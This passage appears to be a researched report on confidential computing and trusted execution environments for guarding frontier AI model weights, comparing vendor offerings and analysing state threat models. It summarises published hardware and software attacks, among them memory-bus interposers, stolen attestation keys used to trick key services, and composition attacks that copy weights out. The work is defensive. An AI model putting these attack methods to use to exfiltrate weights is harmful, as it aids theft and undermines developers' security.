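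The shutdown would help if a thief unplugged the server and carried it away. It might not stop someone who attacked the running machine without triggering the lockout. VentureBeat wrote that even physical possession would not give access to the weights, but it reported no test by an independent laboratory, and Driggers was promoting the product.

Google's contracts take the risk from customers seriously. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* require customers to:

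- limit access to the models to a reasonable number of people who need it to run the service
- keep the hardware in secured rooms, with surveillance and escorts for visitors
- restrict external storage devices and log access
- report security breaches promptly

Google's customers may not extract parts of the models or use the models' answers to build similar ones. Google can suspend a customer's use of the models if the customer breaks the security rules, and government customers have to delete the models when their orders end. The security clause relies on the customer to guard the weights and doesn't mention confidential computing. Relying on the customer is sensible if the likely thief is an intruder or a dishonest employee, but a contract gives Google little protection if the customer is a government that has decided to copy the model in secret.

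### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

OpenAI for Countries is OpenAI's programme of AI partnerships with foreign governments. In the programme's undated security terms, OpenAI promises that no person or organisation will gain access to its models or information systems without its direct approval, and that it will continuously oversee everyone who has access. It also promises to assess the risks of each new model before deploying it and to work with the US officials responsible for export controls.

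The terms state that some advanced models may carry risks "incompatible with certain deployment environments". OpenAI can therefore hold back a model that is too dangerous to run at a particular site. But the terms don't name any such models, set a threshold, specify where the weights will be or commit OpenAI to using TEEs. They show a partner government that OpenAI intends to stay in control, but an outsider can't tell from them how well the weights would withstand an attack by that government.

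For customers who insist on running a model themselves, OpenAI offers its open-weight gpt-oss models, which need no protection from theft because anyone can download them.

OpenAI is also testing a service that might make customers less interested in having closed weights on site. Private Inference, which a small group of business customers began to try in November 2026, processes encrypted prompts in attested hardware so that OpenAI can't read them, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) reports that under a different arrangement, which Anthropic announced in September, customers store their data in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys, and receive the alerts from Anthropic's automated monitoring directly. Both products address privacy worries without giving the customer a copy of the weights, but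 they won't satisfy a government that wants to be able to keep using the model if its relations with the US break down.

The arrangements rely on different kinds of protection:

| Arrangement | Who has the machines | Main protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's reference architecture | The customer or its contractor | Hardware and control of the keys |
| Google's connected server | The customer | Hardware and regular attestation; only a small model is available |
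| Google's air-gapped version | Usually the customer | Contracts and guarded rooms, with support from hardware |
| Cirrascale's appliance | Cirrascale or the customer | Hardware that shuts down after tampering |
| OpenAI for Countries | Not specified | OpenAI's control of access, and withholding models that are too risky for a site |

### Refusing and withdrawing keys

A developer that controls the keys remotely has some power over a machine it doesn't own. The verifier in Nvidia's design rejects any server that fails attestation, including one with a revoked certificate.

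The developer can also disable a key later, for example after a breach or a change of government. In Nvidia's acceptance tests, the model then fails to decrypt the next time it starts. Nvidia doesn't specify a test for a virtual machine that is already running. That machine has the weights in memory and may not need the key again until it restarts, and the customer decides when to restart it.

Google's connected server deals with this by shutting down its confidential virtual machines if it loses contact with Google's attestation service for more than 30 minutes, according to Google Cloud. An air-gapped system can't check in with an outside service. It also has to store some of the reference data for attestation locally, as Nvidia notes for its own design, so it may continue to trust a chip whose certificate the manufacturer has since revoked. Developers therefore have the most difficulty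 cutting off the customers who most want independence from them.

Withdrawing a key does not stop a thief who has already made a plaintext copy of the weights, because that copy works without the KMS. Under Nvidia's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control*, the developer can replace a model's key and retire the old one, but this protects only future deliveries.

The developer might not know that it should withdraw the key. If a customer reads the weights by attaching equipment to the server, the approved program can keep running unchanged, so its fingerprint stays the same and the regular attestations continue to pass. The customer can keep paying for the service while using the stolen copy elsewhere.

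Key control is more useful in a sudden seizure. If soldiers took over a data centre that an American company runs in a partner country and cut the power, the weights would vanish from memory, and the developer could refuse to release the key again. If they left the servers running, a system like Google's would shut down once it lost contact. Either way, the soldiers would have little time to attack the chips while the weights were loaded, unless their government had prepared in advance.

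### The export argument

Supporters of exports can argue that confidential computing makes an unavoidable risk acceptable. Foreign governments will use AI whether or not American companies sell it to them, and those that can't get a closed American model can download Kimi K3. OpenAI describes its programme as a way to help countries build on "democratic AI rails" instead of authoritarian alternatives. A TEE also makes an exported system safer, and the developer can withhold updates from a partner that turns hostile.

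Jang argues that the inference system from Pattern Labs and Anthropic suits countries where the state could compel local operators to cooperate, because it was designed to withstand a hostile host. Jang calls hardware-attested encryption "an obvious consideration" for exports of frontier weights, but warns that it does not amount to robust security. Jang also notes that NIST's guidance on confidential computing doesn't yet cover accelerators, and proposes extending it so that the export programme can set specific requirements.

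The opposing view is that a TEE would give officials false confidence to approve exports they would otherwise refuse. In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI judged that the technology had vulnerabilities and lacked security certifications. ANSSI still considered it a significant extra layer of defence that could make attacks by the host more complex. That supports adding a TEE to a site that is already well guarded, but not relying on one when the customer guarding the hardware might also try to steal the weights.

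Exports also multiply the places where a single failure would release the model. Suppose a developer installs the same weights at 50 foreign sites, each with a 1% chance of theft in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing the weights within the year is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%

These figures are invented, and real thefts would not be independent, because a state that learned to extract weights from one server could use the method on every other server of the same type it could reach. But it would need to succeed only once, so even a low risk at each site could be unacceptable for a model that would help the thief build weapons.

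Much of the disagreement therefore depends on which model a company exports. If open-weight models are almost as good, a thief gains little, and combining a TEE with a contract and remote key control seems reasonable. For a model whose abilities are too dangerous to release publicly, the developer would be relying on hardware whose manufacturer doesn't promise that it will withstand an attack by the customer.

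An export rule would also have to classify models by their weights. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, so installing Fable 5 abroad under a licence would put the Mythos 5 weights there too.

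## What have published attacks on trusted hardware shown?

Researchers have repeatedly broken the TEEs in Intel's and AMD's server processors, sometimes with less than $1,000 of equipment and sometimes with software alone. None of these attacks took the weights of a frontier model. But at least three recovered the secrets that chips use to sign attestations, and a thief with such a secret could trick a developer's key management service (KMS) into releasing the key that decrypts the weights.

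### Devices on the memory bus

A TEE encrypts data before it leaves the processor, so someone who taps the memory bus, the connection to the server's memory modules, should see only ciphertext. In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot.

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and two British universities developed Battering RAM, the cheapest of these attacks. They had already broken AMD's protection in 2024 with $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, but Battering RAM got around them. KU Leuven says an attacker needs only "limited physical access" to the server's motherboard.

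SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes WireTap, an attack that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built. Like Battering RAM, WireTap works only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to DDR5, which newer servers use.

| Attack | Protection broken | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
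|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Sensitive data from protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; on AMD, signing keys from a program inside the TEE |

These prices exclude the server and the researchers' time, but they are far below the $170,000 that earlier work had cited for such equipment. Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts that a hobbyist could buy. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, points out that the TEE.fail attacker must also control the kernel of the server's operating system. That is an extra obstacle for a technician, but not for the company that runs the server.

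TEE.fail exploits a weakness in the memory encryption that Intel adopted to make large TEEs possible. Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, too little for even a small language model. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel switched to a simpler method that always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. An observer can therefore recognise values they have seen before at that address.

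This doesn't make it easy to read weights from the bus. The encryption handles 16 bytes at a time, which is 32 weights at four bits each. The number of possible combinations is:

16³² = 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸

Nobody could compile a dictionary of that size. The equipment also monitors only one memory channel at a time, and Intel's DDR5 servers need at least 16 to use these TEEs. The researchers instead targeted cryptographic keys, which are tiny and can give access to everything else.

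SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD takes the same view. Intel also told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Both companies expect the data centre's operator to keep attackers away from the hardware, which does not help a developer that wants to hide its weights from that operator.

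### Why a leaked attestation key is worse than a broken server

If an attacker breaks into one TEE, the developer may lose whatever that TEE holds. A leaked attestation key can expose the weights even if every server that runs the model is intact:

1. The attacker recovers the key from a genuine chip.
2. The attacker uses it to sign a false statement that the developer's approved program is running in a TEE, and includes their own public key.
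3. The KMS finds a valid signature and the right fingerprint, and sends the data key in a form that only the attacker can open.
4. The attacker decrypts a stolen copy of the weights on an ordinary computer.

The chip in step 1 can be outside the developer's data centre. If the KMS accepts any up-to-date Intel processor, the attacker can buy a server and work on it in private. Chuang and colleagues recovered their keys from machines that Intel's own system rated as fully trusted, so requiring the latest updates would not have exposed the fake.

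The attacker still needs the encrypted file and a way to contact the KMS. A cloud administrator may have both. An outsider would have to steal the file first, and the KMS might reject requests from unfamiliar networks.

Checking the GPU's attestation as well may not solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran programs with no TEE protection. They did not need to break the GPU or recover Nvidia's keys. However, they demonstrated this on software built with DSTACK, a tool for running applications in TDX, and a KMS that firmly ties the GPU's attestation to a particular server might have caught them.

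Their attack on Secret Network, a blockchain system, shows that when many machines share a secret, compromising one can expose the data of all. All of the network's validators hold the same master key inside SGX. The researchers extracted a private key from one validator's TEE and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. A model's data key is also shared across machines, so compromising one of them could expose it.

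The most direct defence is for the KMS to accept only a list of chips that the developer knows are in guarded buildings. An attacker would then have to recover a key from one of those chips, because the KMS would reject a key from a server bought elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists, or checks that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre.

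RAND's condition that the decryption key exist only inside the TEE would also help, because no outside service could send the key to an impostor. But loading the model on another server would still require a check that the server is genuine, and the same forged attestation could pass that check.

### Attacks through software

An intruder can carry out a software attack remotely. However, the flaws that software attacks exploit are usually easier to fix, because the chip maker can issue an update and the KMS can refuse any chip that hasn't installed it.

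*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026) describes a 2025 review by Google and Intel. The companies found one flaw that let the host fully compromise a confidential virtual machine, and four that could leak confidential memory from the TDX module, the Intel software that enforces the virtual machine's isolation. Intel fixed all five before publication, and Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers.

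The review focused on new features such as live migration, which moves a running virtual machine from one server to another. The version of TDX that introduced them had 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0. Cloud companies want live migration so they can repair servers without interrupting customers, but it adds to the code that a model's developer has to trust. The reviewers did not look for side channels that reveal a program's pattern of memory access.

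*TDXploit* (2025) and *TELESCOPE* (2026), which *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* cites, describe side-channel attacks on TDX. The attack in *TELESCOPE* uses a processor's performance counters.

AMD's SEV-SNP has a similar record. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, list several recent attacks that a hostile host could carry out:

- RMPocalypse (2025) and Fabricked (2026) interfere with the way the server sets up its protections when it starts.
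- EntrySign (2025) lets an attacker load unauthorized microcode, the low-level instructions that control the processor.
- StackWarp (2026) can corrupt data in a confidential virtual machine or change which instructions it runs.

AMD has issued updates for these flaws. Shen and Qin also describe a 2025 attack that adds code to a confidential virtual machine through the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system. Trail of Bits found the same weakness in WhatsApp's service.

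Firmware updates protect the weights only if the KMS can verify which version a chip is running. AMD's chips derive a different signing key for each firmware version from a root secret inside the chip, and old firmware cannot derive the keys of newer versions. Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from Milan, the third generation of AMD's EPYC server processors. An attacker with this secret can sign a valid attestation for any firmware version, including one in which AMD has fixed every known flaw.

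Researchers had extracted such secrets in 2021 by physically tampering with the server, but Shen and Qin did it with software alone. The attack requires complete control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, which administrators can often do through a server's remote management system. On Milan, a dishonest administrator or a hacker with a stolen account might therefore forge attestations without entering the building.

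In April 2026, AMD told Shen and Qin that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack depended on a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. That gives developers little reassurance, because the older flaw is in code that AMD cannot change after manufacture. AMD's 2021 fix relied on attestation to reveal outdated firmware, but an attacker with the root secret can fake that attestation. Shen and Qin demonstrated the full attack only on Milan, so the simplest response is to set the KMS to refuse Milan chips.

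### What Nvidia encrypts

Researchers have published much less on Nvidia's confidential mode. The most detailed study, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, examined the H100. It found no way to read weights, but it did find several smaller leaks. For example, the host could see when the processor and GPU exchanged certain commands, and could estimate the size of some transfers from how long they took. The host might also be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia.

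The researchers also checked whether the host could still read the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status. Turning on confidential mode hid almost all of them, but 1,042 fields still returned values. Nvidia has not published what most of these registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether the exposure was harmful.

The study identified six routes by which data travels between the processor and the GPU. Model weights travel along the one managed by CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs. This was the only route whose security the researchers could not assess, because its software is closed-source. They expected Nvidia to encrypt the weights on this route but could not confirm it.

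Nvidia says that everything entering or leaving the GPU in confidential mode must be encrypted, apart from traffic between Hopper GPUs (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

Sources disagree about whether the GPU's own memory is protected. The largest GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that the H100 leaves HBM unprotected and that the B100, from the Blackwell generation, encrypts it. The B100 could not be tested for the paper because no cloud company yet offered one in confidential mode.

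Nvidia's documents do not confirm the claim about Blackwell. Its August 2025 release notes mention encrypted memory traffic for only one GPU, the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the GPU. The notes on the B200, a larger Blackwell chip for data centres, do not mention it. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but this could refer to data on its way in or out. On its marketing page, Nvidia promises only to protect the memory, which could mean blocking access to it.

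| GPU | Traffic with the processor | Traffic between GPUs | GPU's own memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | Encrypted | Not encrypted | Not encrypted; access controls keep the host out |
| B200 | Encrypted | Encrypted | No clear statement from Nvidia |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Encrypted | Not supported in confidential mode as of August 2025 | Encrypted |

The most likely explanation is that Nvidia encrypts memory when the wires to it run across the circuit board, where an attacker could attach a probe, and otherwise relies on the chip package to block access. Until Nvidia states that the B200 encrypts its HBM, developers should assume that it doesn't.

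The B200's encrypted links between GPUs were not available at first. In August 2025, according to the release notes, each confidential virtual machine could use only one B200, so there was no traffic between GPUs to encrypt. A user later confirmed in the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight B200s were working together in confidential computing mode.

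An attacker who could tap an H100's HBM would see weights in plaintext, but would first have to open the package and connect to very fine wiring without destroying the chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes this as difficult and likely to cause permanent damage, and excludes it from its analysis. Encrypted HBM would make such probing much less useful, but the GPU's computing cores would still need the weights in plaintext.

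The processor is an easier target. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against interposers on the processor's memory among Nvidia's goals, but treat "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. Nvidia's confidential mode depends on Intel and AMD processors. Two months after Nvidia updated the paper, the TEE.fail researchers announced that they had defeated this kind of protection on both companies' processors. Nvidia's later design for customers' premises treats all physical attacks as out of scope.

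### From the laboratory to a data centre

The published attacks prove that a signed attestation can be false and that a determined owner of a server can defeat its TEE, but not that an attacker could steal a frontier model from a well-guarded data centre. The researchers had their own machines, as much time as they wanted and no one watching. Most of them attacked CPUs and extracted small secrets, not a terabyte of weights from a rack of GPUs.

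HyperTheft, a 2024 attack, is the closest published result to the theft of a frontier model's weights. It extracted the weights of neural networks running in processor TEEs by watching how the encrypted memory changed, but those networks were far smaller than a frontier model. AMD has since added a feature that hides the encrypted memory from the host's software, though TEE.fail bypassed this protection by reading the memory bus directly.

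Guards and cameras make the bus attacks harder for a lone technician, who would have to fit an interposer, restart the server and control its software. An inspector might notice the interposer, but it is small, and technicians open servers for legitimate repairs. Physical security at the data centre also does not protect against attacks that use a key recovered from a chip elsewhere.

The three interposers cost too little for price to be a defence. In RAND's scheme, even an amateur at OC1 can spend up to $1,000 on an operation, which would cover any of them. The skill to use one and access to a suitable server are much scarcer. Published research reduces the skill required, because later attackers can start from a method known to work.

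Chip makers that exclude physical attacks do not treat a successful one as a security flaw they have promised to fix, though they may still consider such attacks possible.

No theft of model weights through a broken TEE is publicly known. This is only weak evidence of safety, because few companies have said they protect valuable weights this way, and victims often fail to discover or disclose state espionage. A theft that used a forged attestation would be especially hard to detect. The KMS would record a successful request from an apparently genuine chip running the approved program, so a developer that investigated only refused requests would miss the theft.

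## Why do many analysts judge it insufficient against states?

Most specialists who recommend confidential computing don't expect it to stop a determined state on its own. Gekker and colleagues, whose experts ranked it fourth among the field's priorities, write that trusted execution environments (TEEs) "were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats encrypted processing as one of several protections for the weights, along with access control and hardened systems.

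The argument against relying on it has five premises:

1. A state can reach the machines, either physically or through people it recruits.
2. It can tamper with chips or firmware before the developer receives them.
3. It can know of unpublished flaws in the few products on which almost every TEE depends.
4. It can use its laws to compel a chip maker or a cloud operator.
5. One success exposes the weights, and the same method may work on every machine of that type.

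A state needs only one way in, so the argument can survive even if some of these premises are weak.

### Reaching the machines

RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribery, spies, armed break-ins and military takeovers. There is strong evidence that a state could defeat confidential computing if it controls the building. Researchers have defeated the memory protection on Intel's and AMD's server processors with cheap equipment, and neither company promises to stop such attacks. It is less clear how often a foreign state could get that kind of access to a guarded site. RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their views on physical attacks and human intelligence operations varied widely.

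Even companies with a reputation for good security have lost secrets to their own staff. Thiergart cited an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. Taking documents is much easier than reading the memory of a working accelerator, so the case doesn't show that an insider could defeat a TEE. But design documents might help a state find flaws in a chip it wants to attack.

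### Tampering before delivery

Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses all the chip's other protections. The chip would still have genuine factory keys, so its attestations would be valid.

States have planned to tamper with equipment on a large scale. According to RAND, US spy agencies had plans in 2011 to place millions of physical and digital implants. In an experiment reported in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) put a hidden malicious circuit in a wireless device with an AI accelerator. The circuit hid the weights in the device's normal transmissions, and a nearby receiver gradually reconstructed them. The attack worked on four models. A data-centre accelerator has no comparable radio link, so a circuit hidden there would need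 another way to send the weights out.

Testing offers limited protection. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that the chips isolate memory, produce valid attestations and reject unsigned firmware. They also want physical inspections of critical hardware, for example with X-rays. But a state that targets one developer may alter only a few chips. Suppose it has tampered with 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000, and the developer tests 100 at random. Each altered chip has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of testing at least one is:

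1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

Even then, the chip might pass, because a backdoor can stay inactive until it receives a secret signal.

The draft protects network links between sites against untrustworthy suppliers by placing two encryption devices from different companies one after the other, so an attacker would have to defeat both. Developers can't protect accelerators in the same way, because whichever chip does the arithmetic needs the plaintext weights. Thiergart argued in 2025 that the industry didn't have time to switch to a fully domestic supply chain and would need other controls to compensate.

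### Unpublished flaws

Almost all commercial TEEs depend on chips or system software from a few companies, so one flaw can help attack many targets. Researchers have published many such flaws in Intel's and AMD's TEEs, and each existed before it was made public.

RAND's figures for OpenSSL, which many computers use to make encrypted connections, give a sense of scale. People reported 21 high-severity flaws in it over nine years. If a state had found each flaw two years before the public did, the average number it knew about at any time would have been:

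(21 / 9) × 2 ≈ 4.7

No state is likely to have found all of these flaws, but the calculation also leaves out flaws nobody has reported yet. RAND concludes that capable attackers probably have several unreported flaws available at once, but its experts disagreed about how many attackers have large collections of them.

Unlike OpenSSL, much of the firmware that TEEs depend on is closed to public inspection, so outsiders are less likely to find its flaws before a state does.

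### Orders from a government

RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. RAND warns that protecting the weights would be significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. Such a state may not have to break into a data centre, because it can order the operator to let its agents in.

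A government order to a chip maker could do more damage. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues call for, an accelerator accepts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. This keeps out ordinary intruders, but not a government that can make the manufacturer sign malicious firmware. Firmware also implements memory isolation and attestation, so a malicious version could turn off the isolation and falsify the attestation. A developer can configure its key management service (KMS) to accept only particular firmware versions, but the developer will eventually have to approve an update, usually without being able to read the source code.

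Confidential computing makes little difference against the developer's own government, which could order the developer to hand over the weights. A rival state has no direct legal power over AMD, Intel or Nvidia, but it may have power over some of their suppliers, and it certainly has power over a data centre on its own territory. The concern about state legal power therefore matters most for models that run abroad.

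### One success, many machines

How many chips an attack can affect depends on what the attacker obtains. A list of approved chips limits the use of one stolen signing key, but a flaw in the chip's design, or control of the manufacturer's signing process, could affect every chip of that type. This difference matters less for the theft itself, since one copy of the weights is enough, than afterwards, when the developer has to decide whether it can trust any of its remaining machines.

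RAND's answer is to use several independent layers, and the independence is as important as the number. Suppose, for illustration, that any one layer has a 50% chance of failing against a state. The chance that every layer fails is then:

- with one layer: 50%
- with four independent layers: 0.5⁴ = 6%
- with four layers, three of which depend on the same chip: 0.5² = 25%

A developer would therefore gain much more from a guarded room or an isolated network than from another product that relies on the same chip.

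### What current accelerators lack

The SL5 draft identifies several weaknesses in the accelerators on sale in early 2026. Thiergart and colleagues write that memory isolation and code verification on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a TEE in the server's processor. An attacker who defeats that TEE might reach the weights without finding a flaw in the GPU. Because the processor and the GPU come from different companies, a state can also attack whichever is weaker. Commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks, which an SL5 system has to withstand.

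Current accelerators also have no mechanism to stop composition attacks, in which a hostile host combines approved operations to leak data. A simple example uses matrix multiplication, which every language model needs. Normally, the accelerator multiplies the weights **W** by numbers derived from a user's prompt. Suppose the host supplies the identity matrix **I** instead, which has ones along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else:

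**WI** = **W**

The host can call an approved operation whose "result" is the weights themselves, then copy them out with a second approved operation that returns results. Checking each operation's signature would not reveal a problem.

### Two possible remedies

One remedy is to stop trusting the server's processor. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend-CC*, describe a design in which the accelerator protects itself from a completely hostile host. The researchers worked at Huawei and ETH Zurich, and built it by changing the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A chip. It works as follows:

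1. The chip starts up and verifies that the manufacturer signed its firmware.
2. The model's owner sends the weights and the programs for each operation in encrypted form.
3. The chip cuts off the host's access to the memory it will use, and only then decrypts them.
4. Before the model runs, the chip checks the programs and the sequence of tasks, so the host can't insert a task that copies out the weights.
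5. The chip encrypts the results before it lets the host collect them.

The protection slowed inference by 0.91% on a model with 125 million parameters and by 0.028% on one with 8 billion. These results are encouraging, but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, about 1/200 as many as Kimi K3. Dhar and colleagues also left side channels out of scope. Even with the server's processor removed, some general-purpose software remains, because the accelerator's own control processor runs a small version of Linux.

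The developer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Dhar and colleagues designed their approach for a Huawei chip, which would be an odd choice for an American company worried about China. They believe the approach would also work on GPUs and TPUs, but the manufacturers of those chips would have to adopt it.

The draft's other remedy is to fuse many kernels, the small programs that run on an accelerator, into larger ones that engineers have checked for leaks. The host then has fewer operations to combine. If a fused kernel accepts only a list of tokens and returns only the next token, the host cannot supply an identity matrix. Fused kernels would not solve the problems with memory isolation or physical attacks.

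Huawei's researchers needed only new firmware, but the draft requires tamper protection and other features that manufacturers must design into the chip, which takes years. The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A company can do that only if it has already bought suitable chips, which means influencing their design several years earlier.

### Where developers stand

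In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and doubted that anyone could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. In May 2025, Thiergart said that developers were not on track even to have the option of SL5, and that it was unclear whether a company at SL5 could still offer inference.

Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that no frontier developer could yet stop states armed with new zero-days. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and OpenAI are working to bring confidential computing to production inference, as are Amazon and Anthropic. But they also report that no commercial red team can fully simulate the most capable states, so a company that believed it had reached SL5 would have trouble testing this.

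### Faster discovery of flaws

AI is helping people find flaws faster. In May 2025, Thiergart reported that someone had used OpenAI's o3 to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, which people had considered a high bar for a model. Many confidential virtual machines run Linux, so a flaw there could expose the weights inside. Models have since become much better at hacking, and Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos 5 for this reason.

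Defenders can use the same models. A developer can search its program for flaws before signing it, and a chip maker can do the same with its firmware. The smaller the program, the better the chance of finding every serious flaw. Owners of ordinary servers often install updates late. RAND describes criminals who, between 2015 and 2018, were still exploiting flaws from 2010–2012. With confidential computing, the KMS can use attestation to refuse the key to any server that hasn't installed the latest fix.

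Faster discovery helps attackers most when the flaw is in the chip itself. A developer can replace a faulty program within hours, but firmware updates have to come from the manufacturer. Some flaws are in circuits or start-up code that nobody can change, and the only complete fix for those flaws may be to replace the hardware.

### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed,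 so a state could have discovered them earlier.

Confidential computing relies heavily on public-key cryptography, in which each public key has a matching private key. Anyone may see the public key, but nobody should be able to work out the private key from it. The following table shows what could happen if an attacker broke the algorithm behind each use of public-key cryptography. Nobody has announced such a break.

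| Use | Purpose | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation signatures | Let the KMS check that a genuine chip is running the approved program | Forge attestations without attacking a chip |
| Firmware signatures | Let the chip check that an update came from its manufacturer | Make a chip accept malicious firmware |
| Key wrapping | Lets the KMS encrypt the data key so that only the TEE can open it | Open wrapped keys, including ones intercepted years earlier |

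The weights file itself is usually encrypted with AES, which uses one secret key and no public key. The announcement doesn't establish which algorithms are safe. But the remedy the companies support, a faster move to post-quantum standards, mainly concerns public-key algorithms, so developers have good reason to check those first. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the technology executive Matthew Prince, who had been briefed. Prince advised people to assume that the warning covered anything that used RSA or elliptic curves, two common families of public-key algorithms. His advice was a precaution, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has confirmed the assumption.

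A forged attestation is useful only while the key management service accepts the old algorithm, so a developer can remove that danger by switching to a new one. Switching doesn't help if a state has already stored the encrypted model and the message that delivered its key, an attack known as "harvest now, decrypt later". According to the US National Security Agency's advisory of 2 December, which Tsai reprints, adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available".

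Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Hardware may be harder to change than software. Chips like those Thiergart and colleagues describe check firmware with keys built in at the factory, and an update may not be able to replace those keys or their algorithm. In *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. The warning wasn't specifically about accelerators, but a developer ordering them now should ask which algorithms they can adopt. Otto (2026) similarly argues in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that readiness depends on being able to change algorithms, not on trusting any one of them.

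### Reasons to use it anyway

Supporters can accept these arguments and still want confidential computing. Thiergart, who thought the industry was about three years late, argued that developers could still make attacks much more expensive. RAND points out that cost estimates can mislead, because a state that has already built its tools spends little to reuse them. But RAND also notes that each use of an unpublished flaw risks exposing it. If a developer discovers the attack, the manufacturer may fix the flaw, and the state could then no longer use it against other targets.

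A TEE can therefore help even if a state knows how to break it. A fairly common kind of hypervisor flaw may be enough to steal the weights from an ordinary server, but a TEE may force the state to use a rare flaw in the chip, which it might prefer to save for a military target. This should discourage routine espionage more than an operation against a state's top priority, and is consistent with RAND's decision to introduce confidential computing at SL4. The extra steps also give the developer more chances to notice an attack, although a forged attestation could look like a normal request.

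No other single defence would be enough against states either. RAND lists attacks that can get into isolated networks, and it cites US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme as examples of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Rejecting confidential computing because a state could defeat it would also mean rejecting guards, background checks and isolated networks.

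RAND's experts disagreed about how much protection is enough. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient, in which case a TEE adds a margin of safety that a developer may not need. Others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. If they are right, a TEE would fail against such an operation, as would the alternatives, but it could still be worth having against other attackers.

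### A module built for weights

Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, hardware intended to stop the attackers that TEEs weren't designed to stop. It would have no operating system for an intruder to exploit, and a separate monitor would continuously check that the chip was performing only valid operations and raise an alarm if it wasn't.

The hardware security modules that guard cryptographic keys contain fairly simple chips, but a module protecting model weights would need something close to a full GPU. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests adapting existing enclosures and memory that wipes itself when tampered with, but warns that this may take substantial work. Gekker and colleagues add that the designers of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for hardware security modules, did not explicitly consider attacks by states.

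The module could also leak information about the weights through its answers, which always depend on them. Decades of research have shown which operations a key-storage device can perform without revealing its keys, but nobody has done the equivalent work for AI models. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning only the most likely tokens, hiding the model's written reasoning, adding a little random noise, or watching for suspicious patterns of questions. Some of these measures would make the model less useful, and engineers may have to design the model and the module together.

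Someone also has to control the module's keys and updates. The chip maker usually does this for today's TEEs, but Gekker and colleagues think a weight module may need a different arrangement. Updates are also awkward because new firmware changes the fingerprint that outsiders check. The module's owner can't fix a flaw without updates, but a government might compel whoever signs the updates to cooperate.

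A weight module, once built, would help most against physical attacks and flaws in complex software. It would help less against tampering before delivery, because a factory that could put a backdoor in a GPU could also put one in the module, though a simpler design might make the backdoor easier to find.

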